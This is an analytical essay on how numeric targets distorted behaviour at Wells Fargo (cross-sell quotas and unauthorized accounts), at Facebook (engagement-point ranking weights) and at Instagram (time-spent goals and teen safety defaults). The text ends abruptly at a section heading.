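Wells Fargo's target was the average number of products per household, which it called "cross-sell". Products included checking and savings accounts, debit cards and online bill payment. The number was a proxy for close relationships with customers, since the bank's stated strategy was to meet all of a household's financial needs. Wells Fargo published the number from at least 2000 and told investors that cross-selling was the "cornerstone" of its business. Growth in the number also affected some executives' pay. At the end of 2013, the average was 6.16.

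The count included products that customers never used. An idle debit card could stay in the count for up to four years. In 2015 managers worked out that as many as 10 percent of the accounts in the count had not been used in the past year. They considered publishing a figure for active products only, but decided against it, partly because Tolstedt and others worried that investors would ask about past sales practices.

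Each year Tolstedt and her head of planning and finance, Matthew Raphaelson, set a sales plan. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans", because managers expected only half the regions to meet them. Regions passed the goals down to branches, and at every level the bank measured staff against the goals and ranked them against each other. Scorecards changed daily, and some managers phoned their branches several times a day. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

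The plans started from the previous year's sales, which included what regional managers called "junk" accounts. Suppose a branch sold 1,000 products last year and customers wanted 800 of them. If the goal rises by 10 percent and demand stays the same, the branch has to sell 300 unwanted products this year, 50 percent more than last year's 200.

### How staff met the quota

Staff forged signatures, applied for credit cards in customers' names and set up PINs for debit cards that nobody had asked for. They also opened accounts for relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

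The bank tried to guard against this by tracking the share of new accounts that customers had put money into. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if the share fell below 85 percent. Pam Conboy, who ran the Arizona branches, told a district manager to stay above a guideline of 87.5 percent, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of getting to 100. Some staff kept the share up by moving a customer's money from an authorized account into an unauthorized one, which investigators called simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that unhappy customers never got calls for the customer surveys. The chief executive, John Stumpf, took the good survey scores as a sign that the branches were well run.

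Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that fitted the pattern of simulated funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the total, including credit cards, at up to 2.1 million unauthorized accounts. Both figures are upper estimates for those years because some of the accounts may have been genuine, but they exclude accounts opened before 2011.

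This fraud barely raised products per household, the number the bank was targeting. When consultants removed every suspect or unfunded account, the number fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. Counting inactive products raised the number more. In February 2014 the bank announced record cross-sell for 2013, up 0.11 over the year. The Department of Justice found that 0.04 of the rise came from adding a money-transfer product to the count, and the rest from products that had been inactive for at least a year.

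### Fourteen years of warnings

In 2002 investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales promotion, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. The bank's insurance against dishonest staff normally required it to dismiss everyone involved. That would have nearly emptied the branch, so the bank fired several people and got the insurer to make an exception for the rest. A task force then resolved to "better educate" staff about cheating and hold them "strictly accountable".

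The clearest warning came in August 2004, when a manager in the investigations unit reported in a memo that cases of sales cheating had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Staff felt they could not reach their goals honestly and were afraid of losing their jobs. Two other banks had greatly reduced dismissals for sales cheating by changing their incentive schemes, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or ending its sales goals too. The memo went to the chief auditor, a senior lawyer and personnel staff, among others. The directors found no evidence that it went any higher, and a December memo to Tolstedt left out its contents.

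Tolstedt recognized the risk independently of the memo. In 2004 she wrote to Stumpf that a bank that rewards its staff for daily sales alone is "asking for trouble". The same year, an investigations manager wrote about wanting Tolstedt to be "constantly aware of this growing plague".

In 2011 the bank fired 13 employees at a California branch. They wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the bank. The next year a personnel team recommended that Tolstedt's deputies stop raising sales goals. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, took her concerns to the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him and "toe the line". In October 2012 the branch division's own risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was drawing up a plan they knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that Tolstedt was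 "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The bank lowered its goals slightly for 2013.

Tolstedt's team mostly saw the regional managers' complaints as attempts to get easier goals or excuse poor management. They called unwanted products "slippage" and considered it normal for any shop. Until well into 2015, many at headquarters also believed that customers had not been harmed, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm.

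### Why firing people left the quota in place

Between January 2011 and March 2016 the bank fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct. Each dismissal seemed to settle a case, and the departments involved rarely looked at the cases together. The lawyers assessed the risk that a fired employee would sue. In December 2013 the auditors rated the bank's controls "Effective" because the bank was detecting violations and firing the people responsible, so more dismissals counted as evidence that the controls were working.

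In November 2013, after a first critical article in the Los Angeles Times, Stumpf asked how many people the bank was firing for cheating on sales. The answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1 percent of the branch division's staff. Stumpf was pleased because this seemed to mean that 99 percent were behaving properly, and Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. But the 1 percent included only people the bank had caught. If the bank caught one offender in ten, 10 percent of the staff were cheating in any given year.

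Firing staff also cost the bank little. Staff turnover in the branches was at least 30 percent a year between 2011 and 2015, and one witness recalled Tolstedt's view that people would always be willing to work there. Over a year and a half, the bank settled all the lawsuits brought by fired staff over sales misconduct for less than $1 million in total. Replacements got the same quotas and so faced the same temptation. Only nine people above branch manager lost their jobs or resigned over sales misconduct investigations from 2011 to 2015, so almost no one who could change the quotas was punished.

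Some executives did see the problem. Hope Hardison, the head of personnel, worried in late 2013 that the bank was firing people without looking for a cause. The bank paused its proactive monitoring for several months to investigate, but Hardison concluded that the review never found the root cause. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote to a colleague, "This is not systemic." Two days later the board's risk committee received a presentation on the firings. The branch division and the bank's lawyers, who prepared it, had deleted a line saying that the bank had fired about 1 percent of branch staff, and the directors heard of 230 dismissals from one investigation. Internal records showed 1,229 departures for sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

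### Pay, fear or confusion

Writers on surrogation often cite Wells Fargo, where they say people came to treat products per household as if it were the customer relationship. A simpler explanation is that the bank paid people to sell. The bank's directors favored a third explanation, that fear of managers drove staff more than bonuses did. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had been fired or had resigned, and found that these employees often blamed sales pressure and only occasionally mentioned bonuses. The directors conceded that the employees' explanations may have been partly self-serving, and the lawyers did not choose the records at random.

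Pay and pressure are both incentives. Someone who expects to be fired for missing a quota has a stronger incentive than someone offered a bonus of $250 a quarter. Kerr's argument about rewards covers both, and so does the model of an employee with two tasks, in which a strong enough reward for the measured task leads the employee to stop doing the unmeasured one.

Surrogation is a poor explanation for what happened in the branches. An employee who enters a false phone number so that a customer won't complain knows that making a sale is different from serving the customer. Regional managers knew it too, and one wrote in 2015 that "one day we will be asked why" the goals included second checking accounts. In 2012 Raphaelson repeated to Loughlin a saying that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Stumpf is the best candidate for surrogation because he treated record cross-sell as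 proof of Tolstedt's success, but he had also championed the sales model for years and may have been defending it.

Profit also mattered, though not mainly through fees on fake accounts. Low-quality accounts cost the bank money, but Tolstedt's team tolerated them because they feared that stricter rules would also reduce sales of accounts that customers used. Several witnesses said that Raphaelson thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. That is a deliberate trade-off, and better data on customers would not necessarily have changed it.

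### What ended the quotas

| Event | Date | Cost to the bank | Effect on the quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times articles | October and December 2013 | Bad publicity | Lower goals for 2014, still out of reach |
| Los Angeles City Attorney's lawsuit | May 2015 | Legal and consulting fees | Outside reviews, but the quotas stayed |
| Settlements with the city and two federal regulators | September 8, 2016 | $185 million | The bank announced their end five days later |
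| Federal Reserve's growth cap | February 2018 to June 2025 | About $36 billion in missed profits, by one estimate | None, since they had already ended |
| Settlement with the Justice Department and the securities regulator | February 2020 | $3 billion | None |

The newspaper articles led to partial change. The bank lowered its goals, stopped circulating its sales rankings and stopped selling accounts in bundles. Allegations of sales misconduct fell from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. The share of new accounts that customers funded had dropped from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, but it then rose above 95 percent. These improvements suggest that the goals had caused much of the misconduct, although the bank also improved its training and controls in those years.

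Publicity is the most likely reason the bank gave up the quotas altogether after the 2016 settlements. The penalty was too small to explain the decision, at less than 1 percent of the $19.5 billion profit the bank made in 2019. The directors say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements and then pressed management to end the goals. But the board's audit committee had received accurate dismissal figures for 2014 and 2015 in May 2016, and the quotas stayed in place through the summer. In September, the public learned the number too. The bank's shares fell sharply three times, cutting its market value by about $7.8 billion. Tolstedt's removal from her post at the end of July may also have contributed, since her successor had less reason to defend the old plans.

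The quotas ended on October 1, 2016. A new bonus plan rewarded customer service and retention, and base pay made up more of what branch staff earned. Stumpf resigned on October 12.

### The growth cap

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises large banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. It also had to strengthen the board's oversight, and it agreed to replace four directors during 2018.

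The cap forced the bank to repair the system that had failed to pass warnings up. Levitt (2025), in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, describes how the bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk and spent years checking its procedures. A panel questioned the executive in charge of each repair and scored the work out of 100. Executives whose work scored low had to redo some of it. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff assessed the changes. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

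Unlike a fine, a cap costs a bank more the longer it takes to satisfy the regulator. Wells Fargo first predicted that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by up to $400 million, according to MediaPost's *Wells Fargo To Take A Hit On Growth As Fed Scolds It*, and executives thought they could meet the conditions within about a year. By mid-2020, an estimate reported by Banking Dive put the missed profits at $4 billion. Levitt's figure for the first seven years is more than $36 billion, about eleven times the 2016 and 2020 settlements combined.

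That figure assumes the bank would have grown as fast as its main competitors without the cap, which is generous for a bank whose customers had just learned about the fake accounts. The cap was also a response to other scandals that came to light after 2016, so the sales quotas caused only part of the cost. Even a quarter of the estimate would be nearly three times the two settlements.

The Federal Reserve's cap also hurt customers. When the government began lending to small businesses through banks in 2020, Wells Fargo expected to reach the cap after arranging only $10 billion of loans. The Federal Reserve soon relaxed the cap for these loans, but the program's first $349 billion ran out within days, and the bank had arranged only about $120 million of it.

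## Facebook's feed and "meaningful social interactions"

From January 2018, Facebook counted comments, reactions and reshares as a proxy for its users' relationships with each other, much as Wells Fargo had counted products as a proxy for its relationships with customers. Mosseri (2018), the head of the news feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and show them higher up, while posts and videos from publishers and businesses would get less space.

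Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve people's well-being, citing research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for them than interacting with each other. He presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. By the end of that month, changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5 percent, according to Fortune (2018).

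Facebook had a second, less publicized motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz describe a training video in which an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and then gave a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

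The two motives were compatible as long as comments were a good sign of friendship. But arguments between strangers also produce comments, and those serve only the second motive.

Most of the evidence comes from internal files that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied before leaving the company. In 2021 her lawyers gave them to Congress and the US securities regulator.

### The point system

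Staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback those people found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. So the weights partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting.

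In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To count as significant, it needed roughly five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video.

A post with 200 likes and 2 significant comments therefore scored 200 + 60 = 260 points. A post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments scored 20 + 600 = 620 points, more than twice as many.

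Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If all the interactions on the second post came from strangers, its score would fall to 186. If they all came from members of the same group, its score would be 310, still higher than the 260 the first post would get if all its interactions came from friends and counted in full.

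The points did not depend on what a comment said, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word condolence. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the surveys apparently hadn't asked about content either. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had run three tests before the launch, and that its ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

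Staff measured success by this MSI score, and the feed ranked posts by the points that its software expected them to produce.

### When the target hurt growth

The new target worked commercially. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to a November 2019 research note, it also increased revenue and the time people spent on the feed.

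In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and that the company could make up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI was no longer a good way to increase sessions, and that ranking public content worked better.

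Facebook could evidently adjust its target within about five months when the target was driving users away. The episode is also evidence against surrogation, at least in the ranking team, because people who had confused MSI with friendship would probably not have judged it by its effect on sessions.

### What staff learned in 2018 and 2019

In the summer of 2018, data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed list, about things that nearly all white people supposedly say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were struggling.

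Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher checked his complaint against company data. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and data from 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and upsetting news may attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. The researcher still expected some publishers to exploit the pattern, and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value isn't worth the long-term harm.

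In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new algorithm for making its posts more negative. The team estimated that the negative share had risen from 50 to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped. Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own behavior, and the Polish figures are estimates rather than measurements. But parties in several countries described the same incentive, even though admitting to the attacks made them look bad.

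Some findings were positive. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The problems came mainly from the weight given to comments and reshares, so staff could propose removing parts of the formula and keeping the rest.

### Long chains of reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Harmful posts could go viral this way before Facebook caught them. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", the extra credit that the software gave a post for the comments and reshares it was likely to attract further down the chain of reshares.

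As a simplified example, suppose the software predicts that a user's own interactions with a post will produce only 2 points. There is also a 5 percent chance that the user will reshare it, which would lead to another 400 points from people further along the chain of reshares. The downstream credit is 0.05 × 400 = 20 points, which raises the post's total to 22. This post, in which the user has little interest, then ranks above a 15-point post that the user would enjoy discussing with a friend.

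In spring 2020 Facebook removed the downstream credit for civic and health posts, which its software had to identify. Haugen told a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2021 that the software did this badly, and that 80 to 90 percent of even this sensitive material still got the credit.

Stepanov's April 2020 memo was about extending the change to other content. Zuckerberg's condition for a launch was that it not materially reduce MSI. This was hard to meet because MSI counted the same comments and reshares that the change was meant to reduce. Stopping a false story that would have drawn 100 significant comments would lower MSI by up to 3,000 points.

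Haugen described the decision more harshly, probably overstating the refusal. She testified that Zuckerberg chose not to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had "any impact" on the overall metric. But Stepanov had written of a "material tradeoff", and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

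### The angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook counted each of the five reaction emojis as five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed stronger feeling. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an employee warned that favoring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every reaction to four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to count several reactions as one like each, or as nothing. This would have been easier than building software to detect toxic comments, but senior managers had to be comfortable with giving different emotions different values. The company dropped the plan for a worldwide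 change at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Staff raised the idea again later that year without success.

One reason for caution, as an employee pointed out, was that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

In 2020 further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. In September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so the company's reputation played some part in the decision.

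Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before. One likely reason their activity didn't drop is that people rarely used the angry reaction. They clicked it about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks added up to about 2.1 billion points, or 3 percent of the points from likes.

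Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the newspaper's framing and retells the story as engineers trying to work out how to weight a new signal. That account is fair for 2017 but less convincing for the second half of 2019, when staff had both clear evidence of a problem and an easy fix. Fear of losing engagement doesn't fully explain the delay either, because the recorded objection was to ranking emotions.

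Other weights were much larger. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so a live video could count for up to 600 times its normal weight, until the company capped the figure at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook might halve a post's score if it judged the post harmful, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top of the feed. One employee called "civic demotions not working" a "scary thought".

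### Who won the arguments

Meta has cited three goals to justify decisions about its platforms: engagement, healthy public debate and users' well-being. Different teams worked towards each goal, and when the goals conflicted, Meta usually prioritized engagement.

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization creates departments and makes public commitments that satisfy outsiders but makes its daily decisions on other grounds. On this view, Facebook's integrity teams, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, helped the company's reputation even when the company overruled them. But the teams weren't necessarily just for show. Their managers often hired people whose backgrounds and convictions differed from those of other staff, which gave Facebook more employees with a recognized reason to object.

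Facebook also rejected integrity changes to the feed to serve goals other than engagement. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a review process that staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Any significant change of this kind needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments as well as from engineering managers. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said it arose from reasonable concerns that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform.

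A team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who joined Facebook in 2017, met resistance when it proposed "Sparing Sharing", which was meant to reduce the spread of content that the most active accounts favored. Under the engagement formula, a user who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on the feed than one who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some behaved like bots or people working in shifts.

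The policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the change could be unfair to a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies, according to people who heard him. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80 percent, and asked them not to bring him something like that again.

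Kaplan also thought some efforts to make conversations more civil were "paternalistic", and other executives worried that the changes would affect conservatives most. In September 2018 managers told the feed team that its priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". By then a team working on polarization had warned that some of its own proposals were "antigrowth".

The dates of the main decisions suggest that the kind of harm mattered:

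| What staff found | When | What Facebook did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI reduced daily use on Android phones in India | April 2018 | Added video in 11 countries | By the end of September 2018 |
| Deep reshares spread harmful posts | April 2019 | Removed the downstream credit for civic and health posts | Spring 2020 |
| Angry reactions were common on harmful posts | 2019 | Cut the reaction's weight to zero | September 2020 |
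| Parties were posting more attacks | April 2019 | Expanded tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares of political posts | August 2021 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because showing more video is simpler than deciding what counts as political or harmful. But the first row shows that Facebook wasn't too committed to MSI to change it.

Haugen suggested at the Senate hearing that bonuses explained the decision on downstream MSI, since people's pay depended on the metric. She stressed that this was only an interpretation. Bonuses could explain why product teams resisted, but they are a weak explanation for Zuckerberg, who held more than 55 percent of the voting shares and could have changed the bonus formula. Zuckerberg had also publicly announced the new target himself, so he may have stuck with it through escalation of commitment. The files don't show whether he was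 defending his choice or the company's growth.

Some employees seem to have stopped questioning the system. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably", and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". So many experiments had shown that ranking increased usage that people often took its value on faith. This resembles Merton's displacement of goals, although other employees readily argued with the author in the comments.

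### Haugen's disclosures and Facebook's replies

Newspapers began publishing stories from the files in September 2021. Haugen told the Senate that Facebook hadn't set out to build a destructive platform. She blamed an organization in which "the metrics make the decision" and growth teams worked separately from the teams studying harm (Rev, 2021). As a result, she said, new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety work.

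Facebook rejected this account. Its head of policy management, Monika Bickert, said it had never put engagement ahead of safety, and the company said it had spent $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working on safety. Ortutay (2021) reports in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* that the company also called the files a "curated selection" from millions of documents and pointed out that Haugen hadn't worked directly on many of the problems she described. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker gives some support to the complaint about selection by describing the company's internal "posting culture" and explaining why the leaks are easy to misread.

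Zuckerberg replied in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* that Facebook had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site. He argued that a company putting profit first would not have done this. He was right about the time, but staff in 2017 had also been worried about falling interaction, which MSI was meant to increase.

Zuckerberg also asked why polarization was rising in the United States while it was flat or falling in many countries that use social media just as heavily. This is a good challenge to the view that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't address the narrower claim by Facebook's own researchers that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for posting more attacks.

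### The 2020 election experiments

The strongest evidence in Facebook's favor comes from experiments that outside academics ran with the company around the 2020 US election. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users and removed reshared posts for others. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) summarizes the results. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project independently, wrote that these changes did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge. Removing reshares reduced people's political knowledge, perhaps because reshares also include news.

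In another experiment, participants saw less content from sources that shared their views. They became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, and their political attitudes did not detectably change.

These results make it less likely that ranking was quickly changing users' opinions in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about the harm that staff reported in 2018 and 2019, because the parties had changed what they posted in response to an algorithm change that affected everyone. If 80 percent of a party's posts are attacks, a user who follows it will mostly see attacks from it in a chronological feed too.

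The ordinary feed had also improved by the time of the election. Facebook had removed downstream credit from some civic and health posts and stopped counting angry reactions. Haugen testified that the company made the platform less viral before the vote and returned to its old settings afterwards. The experiments therefore compared the alternatives with a partly repaired feed, and might have found larger effects if they had used the 2018 feed instead.

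### Political content since 2021

In August 2021, a few weeks before the first stories from Haugen's files, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. User surveys had prompted a broader push to show less political content, after criticism of Facebook's role in the Capitol attack. An internal document from August 2020, reported by Gizmodo, discusses an existing policy to limit political content in the feed. So Haugen's disclosures can't have caused the change, though they may have made it harder to reverse for a while.

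Facebook had applied its remedy only to political content and left the feed's general target in place, so it could undo the remedy without redesigning the feed. Meta began bringing political content back in January 2025. On January 7 it announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships. It also told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation, according to sources and an internal document in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Without the penalty, false stories were as eligible as true ones for a boost from the algorithm.

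Kaplan defended Meta's new approach to moderation by saying that one or two in every ten of the company's actions against posts may have been mistakes. Researchers replied in Tech Policy Press that Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders, which made them less visible, had been working. Around 2020, information on Facebook spread mainly through Pages, the public accounts that can have huge audiences, but misinformation spread mostly from friend to friend. The researchers attribute the difference to the penalties. If they are right, ending the penalties gives large Pages a reason to post falsehoods again. Kaplan's error rate covers a range of enforcement actions, so it doesn't show how often Facebook was wrong when it merely ranked a post lower.

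Outsiders know only the outline of the 2026 feed. Political posts are back, and the 2025 instruction removed the penalty for misinformation. The latest leaked weights date from 2021, so it is unclear whether a long comment is still worth 30 likes.

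## Instagram, teenagers and time spent

In its 2018 redesign, Facebook gave up some of its users' time on the site to get more comments. At Instagram, the photo and video app that Meta also owns, managers had goals for how much time users, including teenagers, spent on the app. Meta's leaders say they dropped such goals years ago. In 2026 juries in Los Angeles, New Mexico, Tennessee and Oakland heard claims that Meta had harmed children or misled the public about the risks. Lawyers showed the juries internal documents about time spent, safety features and research on young users.

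### From time goals to "milestones"

Zuckerberg wrote in a 2015 email that one goal for 2016 was to increase users' time spent by 12 percent, according to Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*. Particle's *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens* reports that other emails listed "total teen time spent" as a goal and that teenagers were a top company priority in 2017.

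Some exhibits concerned even younger children. Instagram's minimum age is 13, but in 2015 staff estimated that more than 4 million users were younger. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle's *Takeaways* also quotes an argument from an internal document that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about a 2020 internal document on 11-year-olds, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

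A 2022 document set out "milestones" for raising average Instagram use from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. That increase of 15 percent over three years, or a little under 5 percent a year, was much less ambitious than the goal for 2016. The average covers all users, not just teenagers.

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that Meta once had goals for time spent, but that "at some point" he decided teams shouldn't have them and should focus on usefulness and value. He called time spent a proxy for whether people find the app valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). He said milestones were not goals but "something we expect to see" if the company does good work.

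The dates partly support him. Most of the internal documents about time spent date from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. But Mosseri, who moved from Facebook's news feed to run Instagram in 2018, later wrote that Reels, the app's short videos, had "driven time to all-time highs". His "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Instagram launched Reels in 2020, so he had a goal for time spent well after most of those documents were written.

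Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, went further than Zuckerberg when she testified in Tennessee in August. "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent," she said, as MLex (2026) reported from the trial. She said it was tuned to "drive value for people".

These statements could all be accurate, because a company can pursue time spent through its overall goals, its teams' goals, its rules for launching features or its ranking weights. Zuckerberg denied that teams have time goals, Lyons denied that the ranking maximizes time, and the milestones were a forecast for the whole app. None of the three covers how Meta decides which features to launch. If Meta turns down a safety feature because a test shows that it makes teenagers use the app less, then use is still a target in practice, whatever the teams' written goals are. How Meta handled staff proposals is therefore better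 evidence of its targets than the wording of a planning document.

A forecast can also become a target without anyone announcing it. If the forecast is 43 minutes and the actual figure is 41, someone will probably ask the product teams why.

Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer in the Los Angeles case, asked Zuckerberg whether people might do something more because they were addicted to it rather than because they valued it. Zuckerberg replied that this "can be true" but that he didn't think it applied to Instagram. Time spent isn't enough to tell, since people can spend as long on a feed they find hard to put down as on one that stays interesting.

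*Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered Meta in February 2026 to supply new data on time spent after the states argued that the company had skewed the figures downward.

### Whether teenagers' time pays

Lyons also gave a commercial reason for not maximizing time spent. She said Instagram has fresh advertisements for someone who opens the app for a few minutes, but in a 30-minute session it shows fewer of them and they become stale.

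This means that later minutes are worth less than earlier ones, but they can still add revenue. Suppose the first ten minutes of a session earn 5 cents, the next ten 3 cents and the last ten 1 cent. Average revenue per minute falls as the session goes on, but the full 30 minutes earn 9 cents, compared with 5 cents for a ten-minute session. Longer sessions would reduce revenue only if they led people to open the app less often or pay less attention to advertisements later.

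Her point about teenagers is stronger. She put their share of revenue at about 2 percent, and Zuckerberg put it at less than 1 percent. Mosseri testified that Instagram makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group, because few have much to spend and they tend not to click on ads (Fortune, 2026). Parents and campaigners reply that Meta wants teenagers because they may keep using its products for decades. If both sides are right about the money, making teenagers a top priority in 2017 makes most sense as an investment in future adults rather than as a way to earn immediate advertising revenue.

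### Project Daisy

In 2019 Instagram began testing a version of the app that hid the number of likes on a post. The test, known internally as Project Daisy, was meant to ease the pressure on people who compare their like counts with other people's.

The evidence on whether hiding likes improved users' well-being is mixed. According to a brief by the plaintiffs' lawyers that became public in November 2025, Meta's researchers had concluded that hiding likes would make users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. Later tests were "pretty negative to FB metrics", including advertising revenue, and Meta backed away from the plan. But The Wall Street Journal, using the files Haugen copied, reported in 2021 that the pilot had not changed overall measures of well-being. An executive could have cited that result in good faith as a reason to drop the plan. Both accounts rest on extracts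 from a much larger body of research, and Meta said the brief relied on selectively chosen quotations.

In May 2021 Meta gave users the option to hide like counts. According to an internal finding that Massachusetts quoted in its lawsuit, far fewer people used the setting when they had to turn it on themselves, about 7 in 1,000, than when it was on by default, when 350 in 1,000 left it on.

When like counts were hidden by default, 65 percent of people turned them back on, so Meta can reasonably reply that most people evidently wanted to see them. But that default still left those people free to switch. By making hiding opt-in instead, Meta kept nearly all of the engagement that likes produce and could still say that it offered the choice.

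### Private accounts

Hiding likes was a response to a diffuse harm that researchers found hard to measure. Private accounts addressed a more concrete harm, adult strangers contacting children.

According to the same brief, Meta researchers recommended in 2019 that all teenagers' accounts be private by default. Meta asked its growth team to study the effects. By 2020 that team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all supported the change anyway, the lawyers wrote, but Meta did not launch it that year.

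This proposal fits the definition of lock-in better than the others. People in several departments accepted that the default would make teenagers safer, and the recorded obstacle was a forecast of lost users. Because the forecast measured users rather than minutes, Zuckerberg could truthfully say that Instagram's teams had no time goals while the company turned down a safety measure to protect growth.

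In July 2021 Instagram made accounts private by default for new users under 16. It extended the default to everyone under 18 with its "teen accounts" in September 2024.

### A reminder that few people switched on

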